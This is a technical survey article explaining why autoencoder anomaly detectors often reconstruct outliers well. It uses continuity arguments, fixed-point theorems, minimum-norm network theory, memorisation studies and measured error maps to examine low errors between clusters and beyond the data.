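On the same toy data, a non-linear autoencoder with d = 2 and ReLU hidden units (which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise) had an average error of 0.244 on nominal test points and 1.624 on anomalies, with an AUC of 1.000. Non-linear networks can therefore avoid join blindness, which is unavoidable for linear networks that preserve all the groups.

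Bourlard and Kamp proved that an autoencoder with a single hidden layer can at best match PCA, even if its hidden units are non-linear, and *Autoencoders reloaded* restates the result. When the decoder is linear, the outputs still lie on a flat subspace, and PCA already finds the best one. But the theorem covers only the loss on the training data. In the two-cluster example, a sufficiently flexible encoder could match PCA on both clusters and still give the midpoint the same code as (3, 0), for an error of 9. Baldi and Hornik thought it would be more difficult to extend their analysis rigorously to networks of sigmoid units, whose outputs level off for large inputs.

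Far from the data, a ReLU network resembles a linear one, because along any straight line each unit eventually stays on or stays off, and the output then changes at a constant rate. Bouman and Heskes give an example with data on the diagonal of the plane, where a ReLU autoencoder reconstructs points arbitrarily far up the diagonal without error. This requires the output to move along the diagonal exactly as far as the input does. If it moves only 0.95 units for every unit of input, the error stays low for some way beyond the data but eventually grows as 0.0025 times the squared distance.

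Non-linear autoencoders do not, in general, reconstruct the mean exactly. If the output layer is linear, the best output bias still makes the residuals average to zero, so the reconstructions average to μ. In a linear network, the average of the reconstructions is also the reconstruction of the average, so f(μ) = μ. Non-linear networks generally lack this property. For example, suppose a function sends every point on the left of the two-cluster example to (−3, 0) and every other point to (3, 0). The reconstructions of the two clusters average to the mean, (0, 0), but the function sends the mean itself to (3, 0), a squared error of 9. A continuous network cannot jump from one cluster centre to the other at the midpoint, as this function does.

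## Continuity: why something between the clusters is reconstructed

Non-linear autoencoders with the usual units, such as ReLU or sigmoid, are continuous, so a small enough change in the input changes the reconstruction only slightly. *Autoencoding Dynamics* (Kvalheim and Sontag, 2025) defines an autoencoder as a pair of continuous maps. Yoon and colleagues trained autoencoders with a one-number code on two separate clusters in the plane, and they attribute the low errors midway between the clusters to the smoothness of the encoder and decoder. Smoothness here has to mean more than continuity, which guarantees that the decoder has outputs outside the clusters and, under further conditions, that there is a point of zero error, but never guarantees a wide region of low error.

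### A path through the gap

Let E be the encoder and D the decoder, so that f(x) = D(E(x)). Take nominal inputs a and b, one from each of the two clusters. The latent space normally includes every list of d numbers, so it contains the line segment between the codes E(a) and E(b). As the code moves along this segment, the decoder's output moves continuously from f(a) to f(b), tracing a path on the decoder manifold.

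This path has to leave the clusters. Let δ be the shortest distance between them. If f(a) and f(b) are each less than δ/2 from their inputs, the path starts closer to the first cluster and ends closer to the second, so it passes through a point y equally far from both. The distances from y to the two clusters add up to at least δ, so y is at least δ/2 from any nominal point.

But y can be far from the data mean, and even outside the convex hull of the data. If the clusters are centred at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), the path has to cross the vertical line halfway between them, but it could cross at (0, 0) or at (0, 50).

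### From the output back to the code

The decoder's ability to produce y does not mean that the autoencoder reconstructs y. If y = D(z), its error is

e(y) = ‖D(z) − D(E(D(z)))‖²

This is zero only if the encoder sends y back to z, or to another code with the same output. Neither continuity nor the training loss guarantees this.

Yoon and colleagues note that not every point on the decoder manifold has low error, and they search the latent space for codes whose outputs have low error. Bouman and Heskes calculated the same error over a grid of codes and found only a very small region of low error between the handwritten digits 0 and 1. They warn that many inputs share a code, so the error calculated for a code may differ from the error of a real input with that code.

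An autoencoder can reconstruct an input badly even when its decoder can produce that input exactly. Suppose that, in one dimension, the decoder returns its code unchanged, D(z) = z. The encoder sends every input below −0.1 to −3 and every input above 0.1 to 3, with a straight line in between. The decoder can produce every number between −3 and 3, including 1. But the encoder sends the input 1 to the code 3, so the squared error is 4. Apart from inputs near −3 and 3, only those very close to 0 have a low error.

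### Two attractors and a third fixed point

The error in this example is zero at 0, and it must be zero somewhere between −3 and 3 because both are attractors. Let h(x) = f(x) − x, which is positive where the network moves an input to the right and negative where it moves it to the left. Just to the right of −3, h is negative, and just to the left of 3, h is positive. Since h is continuous, the intermediate value theorem implies that it is zero at some input in between, which the network returns unchanged.

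The argument also works for inputs with many dimensions, provided the code is a single number. If f returns x unchanged, then decoding E(x) and encoding the result gives E(x) again. Conversely, if decoding a code z and encoding the result gives z again, then f returns D(z) unchanged. The fixed points of f therefore correspond one to one to fixed codes on a line, and attractors correspond to attractors. Another fixed code must lie between the codes of any two attractors, and f reconstructs its decoded output with zero error.

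Nominal points need not be attractors, however, even if the network reconstructs them perfectly. Consider

f(x) = x + 0.1 · (9 − x²)

This function returns −3 and 3 unchanged but moves every input between them to the right, so the gap contains no fixed point. The error in the gap is highest at the midpoint, where it is 0.81. The gap can lack a fixed point because only 3 is an attractor. The slope of f at −3 is 1.6, so applying f repeatedly drives nearby inputs away from −3, even though applying it once hardly moves them and so gives a low error.

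### Counting fixed points in higher dimensions

When the code has two or more numbers, the intermediate value theorem no longer guarantees a third fixed point, but the Lefschetz–Hopf theorem gives a signed count of the fixed points. It applies if f maps a ball or cube into itself and its fixed points are isolated. Image autoencoders often meet the first condition because a sigmoid output layer keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1.

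Assume also that the fixed points are non-degenerate. At a fixed point, let J be the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how small changes in the input change the output. The fixed point is non-degenerate if J has no eigenvalue equal to 1, and its index is then the sign of det(I − J), either +1 or −1. By the theorem, the indices of all m fixed points satisfy

index(x₁) + … + index(x_m) = 1

At a non-degenerate attractor, every eigenvalue λ of J has absolute value at most 1. The determinant of I − J is the product of the factors 1 − λ. The real factors are positive, and complex factors come in pairs with a positive product, so the index is +1. With k attractors, the other indices must sum to 1 − k. Each is at least −1, so there are at least k − 1 other fixed points. For example, an image autoencoder with ten attractors, one for each digit, must return at least nine other images unchanged.

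The theorem does not require these other fixed points to lie in the gap. Suppose we bend the function x + 0.1 · (9 − x²) to the left of −3 so that it maps the interval from −5 to 5 into itself. It then must have another fixed point between −5 and −3. If this is the only new one, it is an attractor, and the extra fixed point that the theorem requires is −3, the centre of a nominal cluster.

With a two-number code, we can picture the latent space as a landscape where decoding and re-encoding moves each code a step downhill. The attractors are the valley bottoms, and the other fixed points are summits and passes. A pass has index −1, while valley bottoms and summits have index +1. Two valleys require at least one pass, but the pass can be far to one side, and the code halfway between the valleys can be on a steep slope.

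The count also depends on the number of attractors, not the number of clusters. A network with several attractors inside one cluster must have additional fixed points even if the data have no gap.

A fixed point with index −1 cannot be an attractor, because J has at least one eigenvalue above 1 there. Small deviations along the corresponding eigenvector grow each time the autoencoder is applied. Repeatedly applying the autoencoder to random inputs will therefore almost never converge to these points, although their reconstruction error is zero. Finding them requires searching directly for inputs with low reconstruction error.

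### The width of the blind region

A single point of zero error matters little if the error rises steeply around it. For example, f(x) = 3 tanh(x), which levels off at −3 and 3, has attractors near ±2.98 and a third fixed point at 0. With a threshold of τ = 0.1, the detector misses anomalies within about 0.16 of 0. It also accepts inputs within about 0.33 of either attractor, which is correct if the attractors are the nominal clusters. If anomalies were spread evenly over the interval between the attractors, excluding these two accepted regions, the detector would miss about 6% of them.

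The width of the blind region depends on the slope s at the fixed point. An input at a small distance t from the fixed point has an error of approximately (s − 1)²t², so the blind region extends about √τ/|s − 1| to either side, as long as the slope stays roughly constant that far out. The following functions all return 0 unchanged.

| Function | Slope at 0 | Error at x = 1 | Inputs around 0 with error below 0.1 |
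|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tanh(10x) | 30 | 4.0 | within 0.011 |
| 3 tanh(x) | 3 | 1.65 | within 0.16 |
| 6 tanh(x/5.5) | 1.09 | 0.006 | the whole gap |
| x | 1 | 0 | the whole gap |

The third function has attractors near ±2.9 and, like the first two, exactly three fixed points. Yet its error never exceeds 0.01 between the attractors, so using it in a detector is almost as bad as copying the input. We can therefore infer very little from the number of fixed points about how many anomalies a detector will miss.

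A limit on steepness guarantees a minimum width for the blind region. If the outputs for two inputs are never more than K times as far apart as the inputs, an input at distance t from a fixed point has an error of at most (1 + K)²t². The blind region then extends at least √τ/(1 + K) in every direction. Smoothness in this sense can explain low errors around a fixed point in the gap, but continuity alone cannot, because it sets no limit on K. The slope depends on the architecture and training.

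### Data with loops and holes

Continuity can also force high errors on nominal data. Suppose the data lie on a circle of radius 1 and the code is a single number. A continuous encoder must then give some pair of opposite points the same code, even though an angle is enough to identify every point on the circle. As two opposite points move halfway round the circle, they swap places, so the difference between their codes changes sign. The difference varies continuously, so it must be zero somewhere in between, where both points have the same code and therefore the same reconstruction. These points are 2 apart, so at least one of them has an error of 1 or more.

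Batson, Haaf and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Obstructions to Autoencoding*, trained networks on 1,000 evenly spaced points on a circle. The error was low except around one break point, where it was about 1,000 times that of a typical point. A detector would flag the inputs there, although they are as normal as any others. Changing the width, depth, activation function and training algorithm did not remove the break.

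When the autoencoder was trained on a circle with few points in one part, the break moved to that part. Outliers there did have high errors, because the error had to be high somewhere on the circle and added least to the loss where data were scarce. On a line segment, which needs no break, the error was no higher in a sparsely sampled stretch.

Their experiment with a sphere is closer to the case of two clusters. They removed a band around the equator that made up 10% of the surface, leaving two separate caps, and trained autoencoders with a two-number code. Each cap can be flattened into the plane on its own, so a continuous network could reconstruct both caps and give the whole equator a high error, which would suit a detector. Training occasionally produced this result. More often, the network reconstructed the equator well except at a single point, and these networks had a lower overall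 loss. The caps were only 0.2 apart on a sphere of diameter 2, so the result may not carry over to clusters that are far apart.

Batson and colleagues found the same problem in a simulated search for a new particle. Physicists often look for such a particle as an excess of events at one mass, and estimate the background from events on either side. Each simulated event consisted of three particles described by 12 numbers, but the laws of physics confine the events to a five-dimensional surface with the topology of a sphere. Batson and colleagues trained an autoencoder with a five-number code on data that omitted a band of masses around that of the hypothetical particle. Its errors on events from the omitted band had almost the same distribution as its errors on ordinary events. A high error threshold flagged 0.074% of the events from the omitted band and about 0.03% of the ordinary ones.

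*Enhancing anomaly detection with topology-aware autoencoders* (2025) suggests that detection may be best when the code has as many numbers as the data have intrinsic dimensions. The particle search met this condition and still failed. Kvalheim and Sontag (2023) prove in *Why should autoencoders work?* that such a code is enough to reconstruct the data up to small errors. For the circle, this cannot hold at every point, but it can hold outside a very short arc, because a circle with an arc removed can be flattened onto a line.

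A larger code can remove the break but create a worse problem. When Batson and colleagues used a two-number code for the circle, they found errors of similar size throughout the surrounding square except at its corners. The network had learned to copy its input, even when that input lay in the empty middle of the circle. The same may have happened with Tong and colleagues' ring.

### Discrete codes and several decoders

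The argument for a path through the gap fails if the latent space is disconnected. In a vector-quantised autoencoder (VQ-VAE), the network replaces the encoder's output with the nearest entries from a finite list. The decoder then has only finitely many outputs, so some can lie in each cluster and none in between. Batson and colleagues mention units with discontinuous activation functions as another exception, though engineers rarely use them now.

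With discrete codes, the error can be high throughout the gap, but this isn't guaranteed, because one of the decoder's outputs may lie there. An image code with 16 positions, each holding one of 64 entries, gives the decoder up to 64¹⁶ outputs, or about 8 × 10²⁸.

Yoon and colleagues tested a VQ-VAE by leaving one digit out of the MNIST training data and treating it as the anomaly. Its AUC averaged 0.736 over the ten digits, compared with 0.677 for an ordinary autoencoder. When the missing digit was 1, the AUC was only 0.272, so ones usually had lower errors than the digits in the training data. This shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct outliers well without a continuous latent space. The test doesn't isolate the effect of continuity, though, because a missing digit need not lie in a gap between the others.

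Using a separate decoder for each cluster can also avoid the path. Suppose an engineer trains one autoencoder on each of two clusters and scores an input by the smaller of the two reconstruction errors. Neither decoder has to produce outputs near both clusters, so continuity doesn't force either one to cross the gap. But the engineer has to know which inputs belong to which cluster and keep the two reconstructions separate. Blending them with weights that vary continuously with the input would make the combined network continuous again and restore the path.

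Batson and colleagues suggest training many networks on all the data and taking the median error for each input. If the networks break at different points, the median removes the false alarms. But in the particle search they expect every network to interpolate smoothly through the missing band, so the median error would be low there too.

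## What training favours in the gaps between clusters

The training loss does not determine how steeply a continuous network crosses the gap between two clusters, so the width of the low-error region there depends on the inductive bias of the architecture and training method. Researchers describe this bias differently and disagree on whether larger networks and longer training raise or lower the error in the gap.

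### The cost of a ridge

A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and computes a linear function f(x) = Ax + c in each, with its own A and c. Inside a region the error is ‖(I − A)x − c‖², which is convex, as it is for a linear autoencoder. If a straight path across the gap between two clusters stays inside one region, the error along it never exceeds the larger of the errors at its two ends. The error can therefore be higher in the gap than at both ends only if the network changes slope somewhere along the path.

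With one-dimensional inputs, we can calculate how much the slope must change to produce a ridge. Suppose the network copies its input exactly on both clusters, the gap between them has width g, and the error reaches h² in the middle. The deviation f(x) − x then has to go from 0 to h and back to 0. The total change of slope is smallest when the deviation rises in a straight line at slope 2h/g and then falls in a straight line at slope −2h/g. The slope changes by 2h/g at the start, 4h/g at the peak and 2h/g at the end, so the total is 8h/g. For a gap of width 5 and a peak error of 4 (h = 2), the total is 3.2, whereas copying the input across the gap requires no change of slope.

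These changes do not lower the training loss, and weight decay penalises them. A hidden unit with input weight w and output weight a changes the slope by |aw| at the point where it switches on, and half the sum of its squared weights is at least |aw|. In a network with one hidden layer, a ridge with a total slope change of 3.2 therefore adds at least 3.2 to this penalty. Since the total change, 8h/g, falls as the gap width g grows, inputs in wide gaps should be easier to reject than those in narrow ones.

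A network can still change slope in the gap because random initial weights place some switching points there. It also has to change slope between groups that extend in different directions, which may be why the ReLU autoencoder in Yamaç and colleagues' toy example had high errors on anomalies.

### The smallest weights that fit noisy data

We know exactly which function has the smallest weights for a closely related kind of network, the denoiser, which learns to map noisy copies of each training point back to the clean point. Zeno, Ongie and colleagues (2023) studied denoisers in *How do Minimum-Norm Shallow Denoisers Look in Function Space?* Their network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and a skip connection, a direct linear path from input to output. The penalty on weight size covers the weights of the hidden units but not the biases or the skip connection. They assume that the noisy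 copies of different points do not overlap, and look for the function with the smallest penalty among those that map every copy exactly to its clean point.

For one-dimensional inputs they prove that there is only one such function. Its output is constant around each clean point, as far as the noisy copies reach, and follows a straight line between one constant stretch and the next. Beyond the outermost copies, the output stays at the outermost clean point. If a and b are neighbouring clean points and their copies reach ε to either side, the function in the gap is

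f(x) = a + (b − a)/(b − a − 2ε) · (x − a − ε)

The deviation f(x) − x rises linearly from −ε at one edge of the gap to +ε at the other, so the squared error is zero in the middle and never exceeds ε². The noisy copies at the edges have an error of exactly ε² when the output is compared with the noisy input. If normal inputs vary as much as the noisy copies did, a threshold that accepts all of them also accepts every input in the gap.

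If normal inputs stay close to the clean points, the threshold can be lower, and the amount of noise in training matters. The values below are for clean points at −3 and 3 and a threshold of 0.1.

| Reach of the noise, ε | Slope in the gap | Highest error in the gap | Inputs around the midpoint with error below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.03 | 0.01 | the whole gap |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.25 | within 1.58 |
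| 1 | 1.5 | 1 | within 0.63 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | within 0.16 |

More noise makes the crossing steeper because it puts training inputs in space that would otherwise be empty. With little noise, the crossing is almost as gradual as copying the input, like the shallowest of the tanh functions above.

Experimenters can also distinguish this solution from linear shrinkage by where the error is lowest. With equal noise on both sides, the error is zero halfway between the two clean points that border the gap, however many points each cluster contains. With shrinkage, the error is lowest at the mean, which moves towards the larger cluster.

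An ordinary autoencoder has no noise in its inputs. Zeno and colleagues note that the function with the lowest penalty is then the identity, because the unpenalised skip connection fits the data on its own. The error would be zero everywhere, including far from the data. Even a little noise changes the result outside the data, where the output becomes constant and the error grows with the squared distance. Most autoencoders have no skip connection, but a single ReLU unit that switches on to the left of all the data can copy a one-dimensional input across the data's whole range. A bottleneck could prevent copying in higher dimensions, but the network in this theory doesn't have one.

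Zeno and colleagues trained networks on four equally spaced points and found the predicted straight lines between them. They compared these networks with the best possible denoiser for Gaussian noise around those points, which sends almost every input to the nearest clean point when the noise is low. For clean points at −3 and 3, such a function has an error of nearly 9 close to the midpoint, so it would be a much better detector. Networks do not learn it because Gaussian noise so rarely reaches the middle of the gap that training would need an exponentially large number of noisy copies.

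They also prove that, when the noise is low enough, the straight-line solution removes noise from new data better than the nearest-point denoiser. The proof assumes that new data can occur everywhere between the training points, which is reasonable between neighbouring points in a cluster but false for a real gap between clusters. The training data alone don't distinguish these two cases, so the bias that helps the network generalise within a cluster also lowers the error between clusters.

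### Triangles of training points

In higher dimensions, the smallest-weight solution does not reconstruct inputs well in every gap between clusters. Zeno and colleagues simplify the problem by requiring the output to be constant on a small ball around each training point. If all the training points lie on one line, the output depends only on an input's position along that line. The reconstruction error is then low between the points but large for inputs far from the line.

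When three training points form a triangle, the result depends on its angles. Zeno and colleagues prove that, for an obtuse triangle, the function a network can represent with the smallest weight norm is the sum of two one-dimensional functions, one along each side that meets at the obtuse corner. Take the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (−2, 3.46), which form an angle of 120° at the origin. As the balls around the points shrink, the error at (2, 0), halfway along one of the sides that meet at the origin, goes to zero. At (1, 1.73), the midpoint of the longest side, the output approaches (0.5, 0.87), so the error approaches 1.

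For an equilateral triangle, the solution has a different form, and as the balls shrink it reproduces the triangle's whole interior. Zeno and colleagues prove this form for the equilateral case and conjecture it for all acute triangles. Networks they trained with weight decay and 100 noisy copies matched the predictions for an obtuse and an acute triangle.

In the obtuse case, then, a point halfway between two training points can have a substantial reconstruction error even though it lies inside the convex hull. Whether the network reconstructs points between two clusters well may depend on where the other clusters are. This is more specific than the claim that autoencoders reconstruct points in the hull well, but it comes from a theory of networks with one hidden layer. Zeno and colleagues leave deeper and convolutional networks to future work.

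### Training examples as attractors

Work on memorisation seems to suggest the opposite. An autoencoder with far more weights than it needs can fit its training data almost perfectly, which makes every training example almost exactly a fixed point. Radhakrishnan, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders*, found that training tends to turn these fixed points into attractors. They trained a fully connected autoencoder with 10 layers and 512 units per hidden layer on 100 points from a rolled-up sheet in three-dimensional space. They then applied it repeatedly to 1,000 points on a grid, and most ended up at a training point.

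In *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2019) obtained the same result with 500 small photographs, all of which became attractors. They searched for other attractors by starting from 40,000 unseen photographs and 20,000 images of random noise, and found none. If the conditions of the Lefschetz–Hopf theorem hold, the network also had at least 499 other fixed points, which this search would almost never find.

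Whether a training example becomes an attractor depends on training as well as architecture. Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove that, for common smooth activation functions, infinitely many settings of the weights reconstruct a training example perfectly without making it an attractor. They also prove that, for a single training example and suitable starting weights, gradient descent does make it an attractor. In experiments with 100 handwritten digits, the number of digits that became attractors rose with depth and mostly with width.

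| Hidden layers | 128 units per layer | 256 units per layer | 512 units per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 2 | 8 | 24 |
| 21 | 56 | 68 | 75 |
| 31 | 92 | 90 | 99 |

Convolutional networks depend more on depth, because each layer connects a pixel only to its neighbours. In the linear case with 3 × 3 filters, Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove that memorising arbitrary images of s × s pixels takes at least s − 1 layers, however many filters each layer has. For 28 × 28 digits this means at least 27 layers, though they found that downsampling reduces the number considerably.

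The scale of the data can matter too. In *Associative Memory in Iterated Overparameterized Sigmoid Autoencoders*, Jiang and Pehlevan (2020) found theoretically that, in infinitely wide sigmoid networks trained on several examples, attractors appear as the norm of the inputs increases.

### Does memorisation raise the error in the gap?

Whether memorisation raises the reconstruction error depends on how strongly the training examples attract other inputs. A detector applies the autoencoder once, whereas these experiments apply it many times. In one dimension, an input at a distance of 1 from an attracting training example has a squared error of 0.0025 if the slope is 0.95 and 1 if the slope is 0, but repeated application brings it to that example in both cases. Radhakrishnan and colleagues observed weak attraction in a network that had memorised 2,000 digits. A single pass could return a test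 digit almost unchanged, although further passes led to a training digit.

Very strong attraction to training examples raises the reconstruction error in the gaps between clusters. In 2018, Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network with 14 layers of 128 units on 20 digits, and it mapped arbitrary images to a training digit in one pass. The error of such a network is roughly the squared distance to some training image, so it is high throughout the gap. But it is also high for new normal images that differ from the training images, much as it would be if the detector compared each input with stored examples.

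The smallest-weight denoiser can memorise its training points and still have low error in the gaps. Zeno and colleagues prove that each pass moves every input closer to a training point, except for one fixed point in each gap. Yet the error in the gap never exceeds ε². Radhakrishnan and colleagues likewise prove that a network can have every training example as an attractor and still have an arbitrarily small average error on the data distribution. Their proof does not show that training finds such networks.

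### Learning to copy from one image

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019), in *Identity Crisis*, tested the bias of different architectures by training networks to reproduce one image, a handwritten 7. The identity function, which copies every input, and a constant function, which always returns the 7, both fit this image perfectly. None of the networks had a bottleneck, so all could represent the identity.

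Convolutional networks with up to five layers nearly copied every input, while a network with 20 layers returned the 7 for every input. At intermediate depths, the networks behaved more like edge detectors. Making the filters in a five-layer network large enough to cover the whole image also pushed it towards the constant function.

Deep fully connected networks returned the 7 as well, but shallow ones returned something like random noise for inputs unlike the 7. For a single linear layer, Zhang and colleagues derive the reason. Let p be the part of the input parallel to the training image, q the perpendicular part, and R the matrix of random initial weights. After training,

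f(x) = p + Rq

Training changes only how the layer treats p, so its response to q still depends on the initial weights. If those weights start at zero, as in one of Radhakrishnan and colleagues' proofs, the network removes q by projecting the input onto the training image. The error is then ‖q‖².

These extreme results change when the training set is larger. Zhang and colleagues also trained three networks on 60,000 digits: a 20-layer convolutional network, a 10-layer fully connected network and a single fully connected layer. All three reproduced unseen digits and blends of two digits well. Blends lie inside the convex hull, so this is direct evidence that very different architectures can reconstruct inputs between training images. Outside the hull, only the convolutional network came reasonably close to copying its input, even though a 20-layer convolutional network trained on one image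 had learned a constant function. A bias towards the constant function with very little data therefore does not imply high errors in the gaps of a large dataset.

### The identity shortcut

In *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection*, You, Cui and colleagues (2022) attribute low reconstruction errors for anomalies in industrial inspection to the identity shortcut. They used MVTec-AD, a collection of photographs of 15 kinds of products and materials, some with defects. They trained each network on normal images from all 15 classes together, to reconstruct features that a pretrained image network had extracted, and measured how well it detected anomalies every 10 epochs.

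As the training loss kept falling, detection peaked and then became much worse. This happened with a fully connected network and a convolutional network, and to a lesser degree with a transformer. When You and colleagues trained a separate fully connected network for each class, detection kept improving as the loss fell. They conclude that, for a single network trained on many classes, copying the input is easier than learning the classes' joint distribution.

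Their theoretical argument considers a single layer y = xw + b with a square weight matrix w. The loss can push w towards the identity matrix and b towards zero, and the layer then reproduces anomalies too. But w has to be the identity only if the training features span the whole feature space. Otherwise, the solution with the smallest weights reproduces only features within their span. Combining 15 classes enlarges that span, so the layer would reproduce more anomalies even if training did not favour copying in particular.

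*Dinomaly* (2024), a paper on multi-class detection, gives an explanation close to this alternative. It attributes the shortcut to the diversity of the normal classes, arguing that this diversity leads the network to generalise to patterns it was not trained on. The decline in detection that You and colleagues measured fits both copying and wide generalisation. One could distinguish the two by testing the trained network on random features, which a copying network would reproduce as well as it reproduces defects.

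Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, reject the identity shortcut as an explanation for autoencoders with a small code. In their network, one linear layer reduces D features to a code of d numbers and another expands it back to D features. Copying every possible feature vector would require the product of the two weight matrices to be the D × D identity. They count D² equations in 2Dd adjustable weights and conclude that copying is impossible if d < D/2.

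The conclusion is correct, but comparing ranks is a better way to reach it than counting equations. The product has rank at most d and the identity has rank D, so copying is impossible for any d below D. Neither argument rules out copying on a smaller set of feature vectors that includes some anomalies. Cai and colleagues observe that autoencoders with d < D/2 still reconstruct some abnormal regions, and they attribute this to generalisation.

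They suggest that the code should carry only enough information to reconstruct healthy images, since extra capacity could encode lesions. Their experiments on medical scans support a small code, but the best size varied.

| Code size d | RSNA chest X-rays | VinDr-CXR chest X-rays | Brain Tumor MRI | BraTS2021 brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.605 | 0.486 | 0.865 | 0.805 |
| 32 | 0.628 | 0.525 | 0.871 | 0.821 |
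| 16 | 0.675 | 0.564 | 0.859 | 0.826 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.613 | 0.708 | 0.794 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.594 | 0.366 | 0.728 |

For the RSNA scans, D/2 was 512, so a code of 128 numbers was too small for the network to copy every input. Detection was still poor at that size, and on the other set of chest X-rays it was no better than chance. Codes of more than 512 numbers did not lead to copying either, since errors were still lowest on normal training images, higher on normal test images and highest on abnormal ones. With a code of a single number, the abnormal brain scans in one dataset usually had lower errors than the normal ones. The identity shortcut cannot explain that result, or the low errors on inputs between two clusters in Yoon and colleagues' experiment, which also used a single-number code.

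Limiting the information in the code also protects better against lesions than against outliers in gaps. Cai and colleagues describe an abnormal image as a healthy image plus a lesion, and encoding the lesion takes additional information. An input midway between two normal clusters may need no additional information, because a code halfway between two normal codes may be enough to describe it.

Networks without such a tight bottleneck may still copy their inputs. *ShortcutBreaker* (2025) reports that the feature noise used by You and colleagues and the noisy bottleneck in *Dinomaly* do little to prevent this copying on complex medical and industrial datasets.

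### Stopping before the network learns the outliers

The accounts so far concern what a network has learned by the end of training, but the order in which it learns also affects detection. When the training data contain some outliers, the error on normal points often falls first. Because of this inlier-memorisation effect, an undertrained network can be a better detector than a fully trained one. Kim and Kim (2026), in *What Drives the Inlier-Memorization Effect?*, prove that the effect occurs under certain conditions.

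They assume that the normal data form clusters whose points are all within ε_c of their cluster's centre, and that the closest two centres are δ apart. An outlier is a point with an additional displacement o, and it counts as well separated if

‖o‖ > δ + 2ε_c

For some learning rate, there is a period of training during which every well-separated outlier has a larger error than every normal point. This result assumes that the autoencoder has one hidden layer without biases and that gradient descent trains only the encoder. It also assumes that no training point has a norm above 1, that outliers make up only a limited fraction of each cluster, and that some further regularity conditions hold.

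This period lasts longer when the clusters are compact, far apart and similar in size, when outliers are rare, and when the initial weights already capture the clusters. But a larger distance between clusters also raises δ + 2ε_c, which excludes more outliers from the guarantee.

The guarantee never covers the midpoint between the two closest clusters, since that point is only δ/2 from each centre, but it can cover the midpoint of a wider gap. Suppose three clusters on a line are centred at −0.8, −0.6 and 0.8, with ε_c = 0.02. Then δ = 0.2, and an outlier counts as well separated if its displacement is more than 0.24. The midpoint of the wide gap is 0.1, which is 0.7 from the nearest centre, so the guarantee covers an outlier there but not one at −0.7, the midpoint of the narrow gap.

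The theorem also assumes that the outliers are in the training set, so early stopping helps by ending training before the model fits them. In You and colleagues' experiment, detection became worse even though the training images were all normal, so something other than training on the outliers must have lowered the outliers' errors. An engineer with clean data therefore cannot use Kim and Kim's result to decide when to stop.

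The accounts differ on how the error in a gap should change with the network's design and the length of training.

| Account | More layers | More units per layer | Smaller code | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest weights, few changes of slope | No prediction, because the theory covers one hidden layer | No change once the network can represent the cheapest function | No prediction, because the theory has no bottleneck | Low error remains when training ends |
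| Memorisation | Higher error if attraction becomes strong | Higher error if attraction becomes strong, though extra filters cannot replace depth in linear convolutional networks | No clear prediction | Higher error if attraction becomes strong |
| Identity shortcut | No clear prediction | Lower error if narrow layers had prevented copying | Higher error, because the network can no longer copy everything | Lower error, especially with many normal classes |
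| Inlier memorisation, with outliers in the training data | No prediction, because the theory covers one hidden layer | No prediction, because the theorem allows any width | No separate prediction, because the hidden layer is the code | Well-separated outliers have higher errors than normal points for a limited period, after which the guarantee ends |

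## Measured maps of where the error is low

When inputs have only two dimensions, a researcher can calculate the reconstruction error at every point of a fine grid and plot it as a colour map. Bouman drew such maps for several small autoencoders in his doctoral dissertation, *Rethinking Anomaly Detection* (2025), one chapter of which is a later version of his paper with Heskes. The maps cover both the gap between clusters and the space beyond the data, so they can show whether the low errors that theory allows occur after ordinary training.

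### Small networks in the plane

Bouman used three artificial datasets: a Gaussian cluster of 100 points, two Gaussian clusters of 100 points each, and 100 points scattered around the parabola x₂ = x₁². Most networks had layers of 2, 5, 1, 5 and 2 units, so the code was a single number. For the parabola he also trained a larger network with layers of 2, 100, 20, 1, 20, 100 and 2 units. The output layer was linear, and the other layers used either ReLU or sigmoid units. He coloured areas red where the mean squared error was below 0.1.

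| Data | Units | Where the error was low outside the data |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster | ReLU | An area well beyond the cluster |
| Parabola, small and large network | ReLU | Even larger areas beyond the data |
| Two clusters | ReLU | An area between the clusters |
| One cluster | Sigmoid | Hardly anywhere, since the low error ended at the outermost points |
| Two clusters | Sigmoid | A line across the gap, with lower errors than many nominal points |

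The first of these results is the most worrying for outlier detection, because the error beyond the cluster was lower than in much of the area the cluster occupied. A threshold high enough to accept most of the nominal points would therefore also accept these remote points.

### Beyond the data

Bouman attributes the low errors beyond the data to the linear behaviour of ReLU networks there, since a linear autoencoder can reconstruct points at any distance. The errors can be low enough to cause problems even when the encoder and decoder do not match exactly. This happened in the map of the single cluster, where they matched less well further out in the direction (−1, −1).

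In these small networks the code unit was a ReLU, so the code could not be negative. The decoder manifold was therefore a curve that started at the output for code 0 and could extend to infinity in only one direction. Such a network can have low errors arbitrarily far from the data on one side, but not on two opposite sides. A linear code unit would remove this restriction.

Sigmoid units level off for large positive and negative inputs, so a sigmoid network's outputs stay within a bounded region even if its last layer is linear. Far enough from that region, the error must grow roughly with the squared distance. The error can still be low a little way beyond the data, but not arbitrarily far from it.

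Bouman generalises from these two cases by smoothness, expecting activation functions with a kink, like the ReLU, to suffer most from out-of-bounds reconstruction and infinitely differentiable ones, like the sigmoid, to behave better. But smoothness is probably the wrong property, because behaviour far from the data depends on whether the units level off. The softplus function, log(1 + eˣ), is infinitely differentiable, yet for large inputs it is almost identical to the ReLU, so it should allow the same linear extrapolation. A ReLU capped at 1 has two kinks but levels off like a sigmoid.

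### Between the two clusters

For the ReLU network, Bouman suggests that the units responsible for the gap had stayed close to their initial weights because, in such a small, shallow network, they could not help reconstruct any of the training points. The low error would then depend partly on the initial weights and the size of the network, so it would be useful to test whether it persists in larger networks.

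For the sigmoid network, he suggests that different sigmoids reconstruct the two clusters and that they mix where they meet. The result was a line at right angles to the first principal component, along which the error was much lower than he expected. A simple function produces the same pattern:

f(x₁, x₂) = (3 tanh(x₁), 0)

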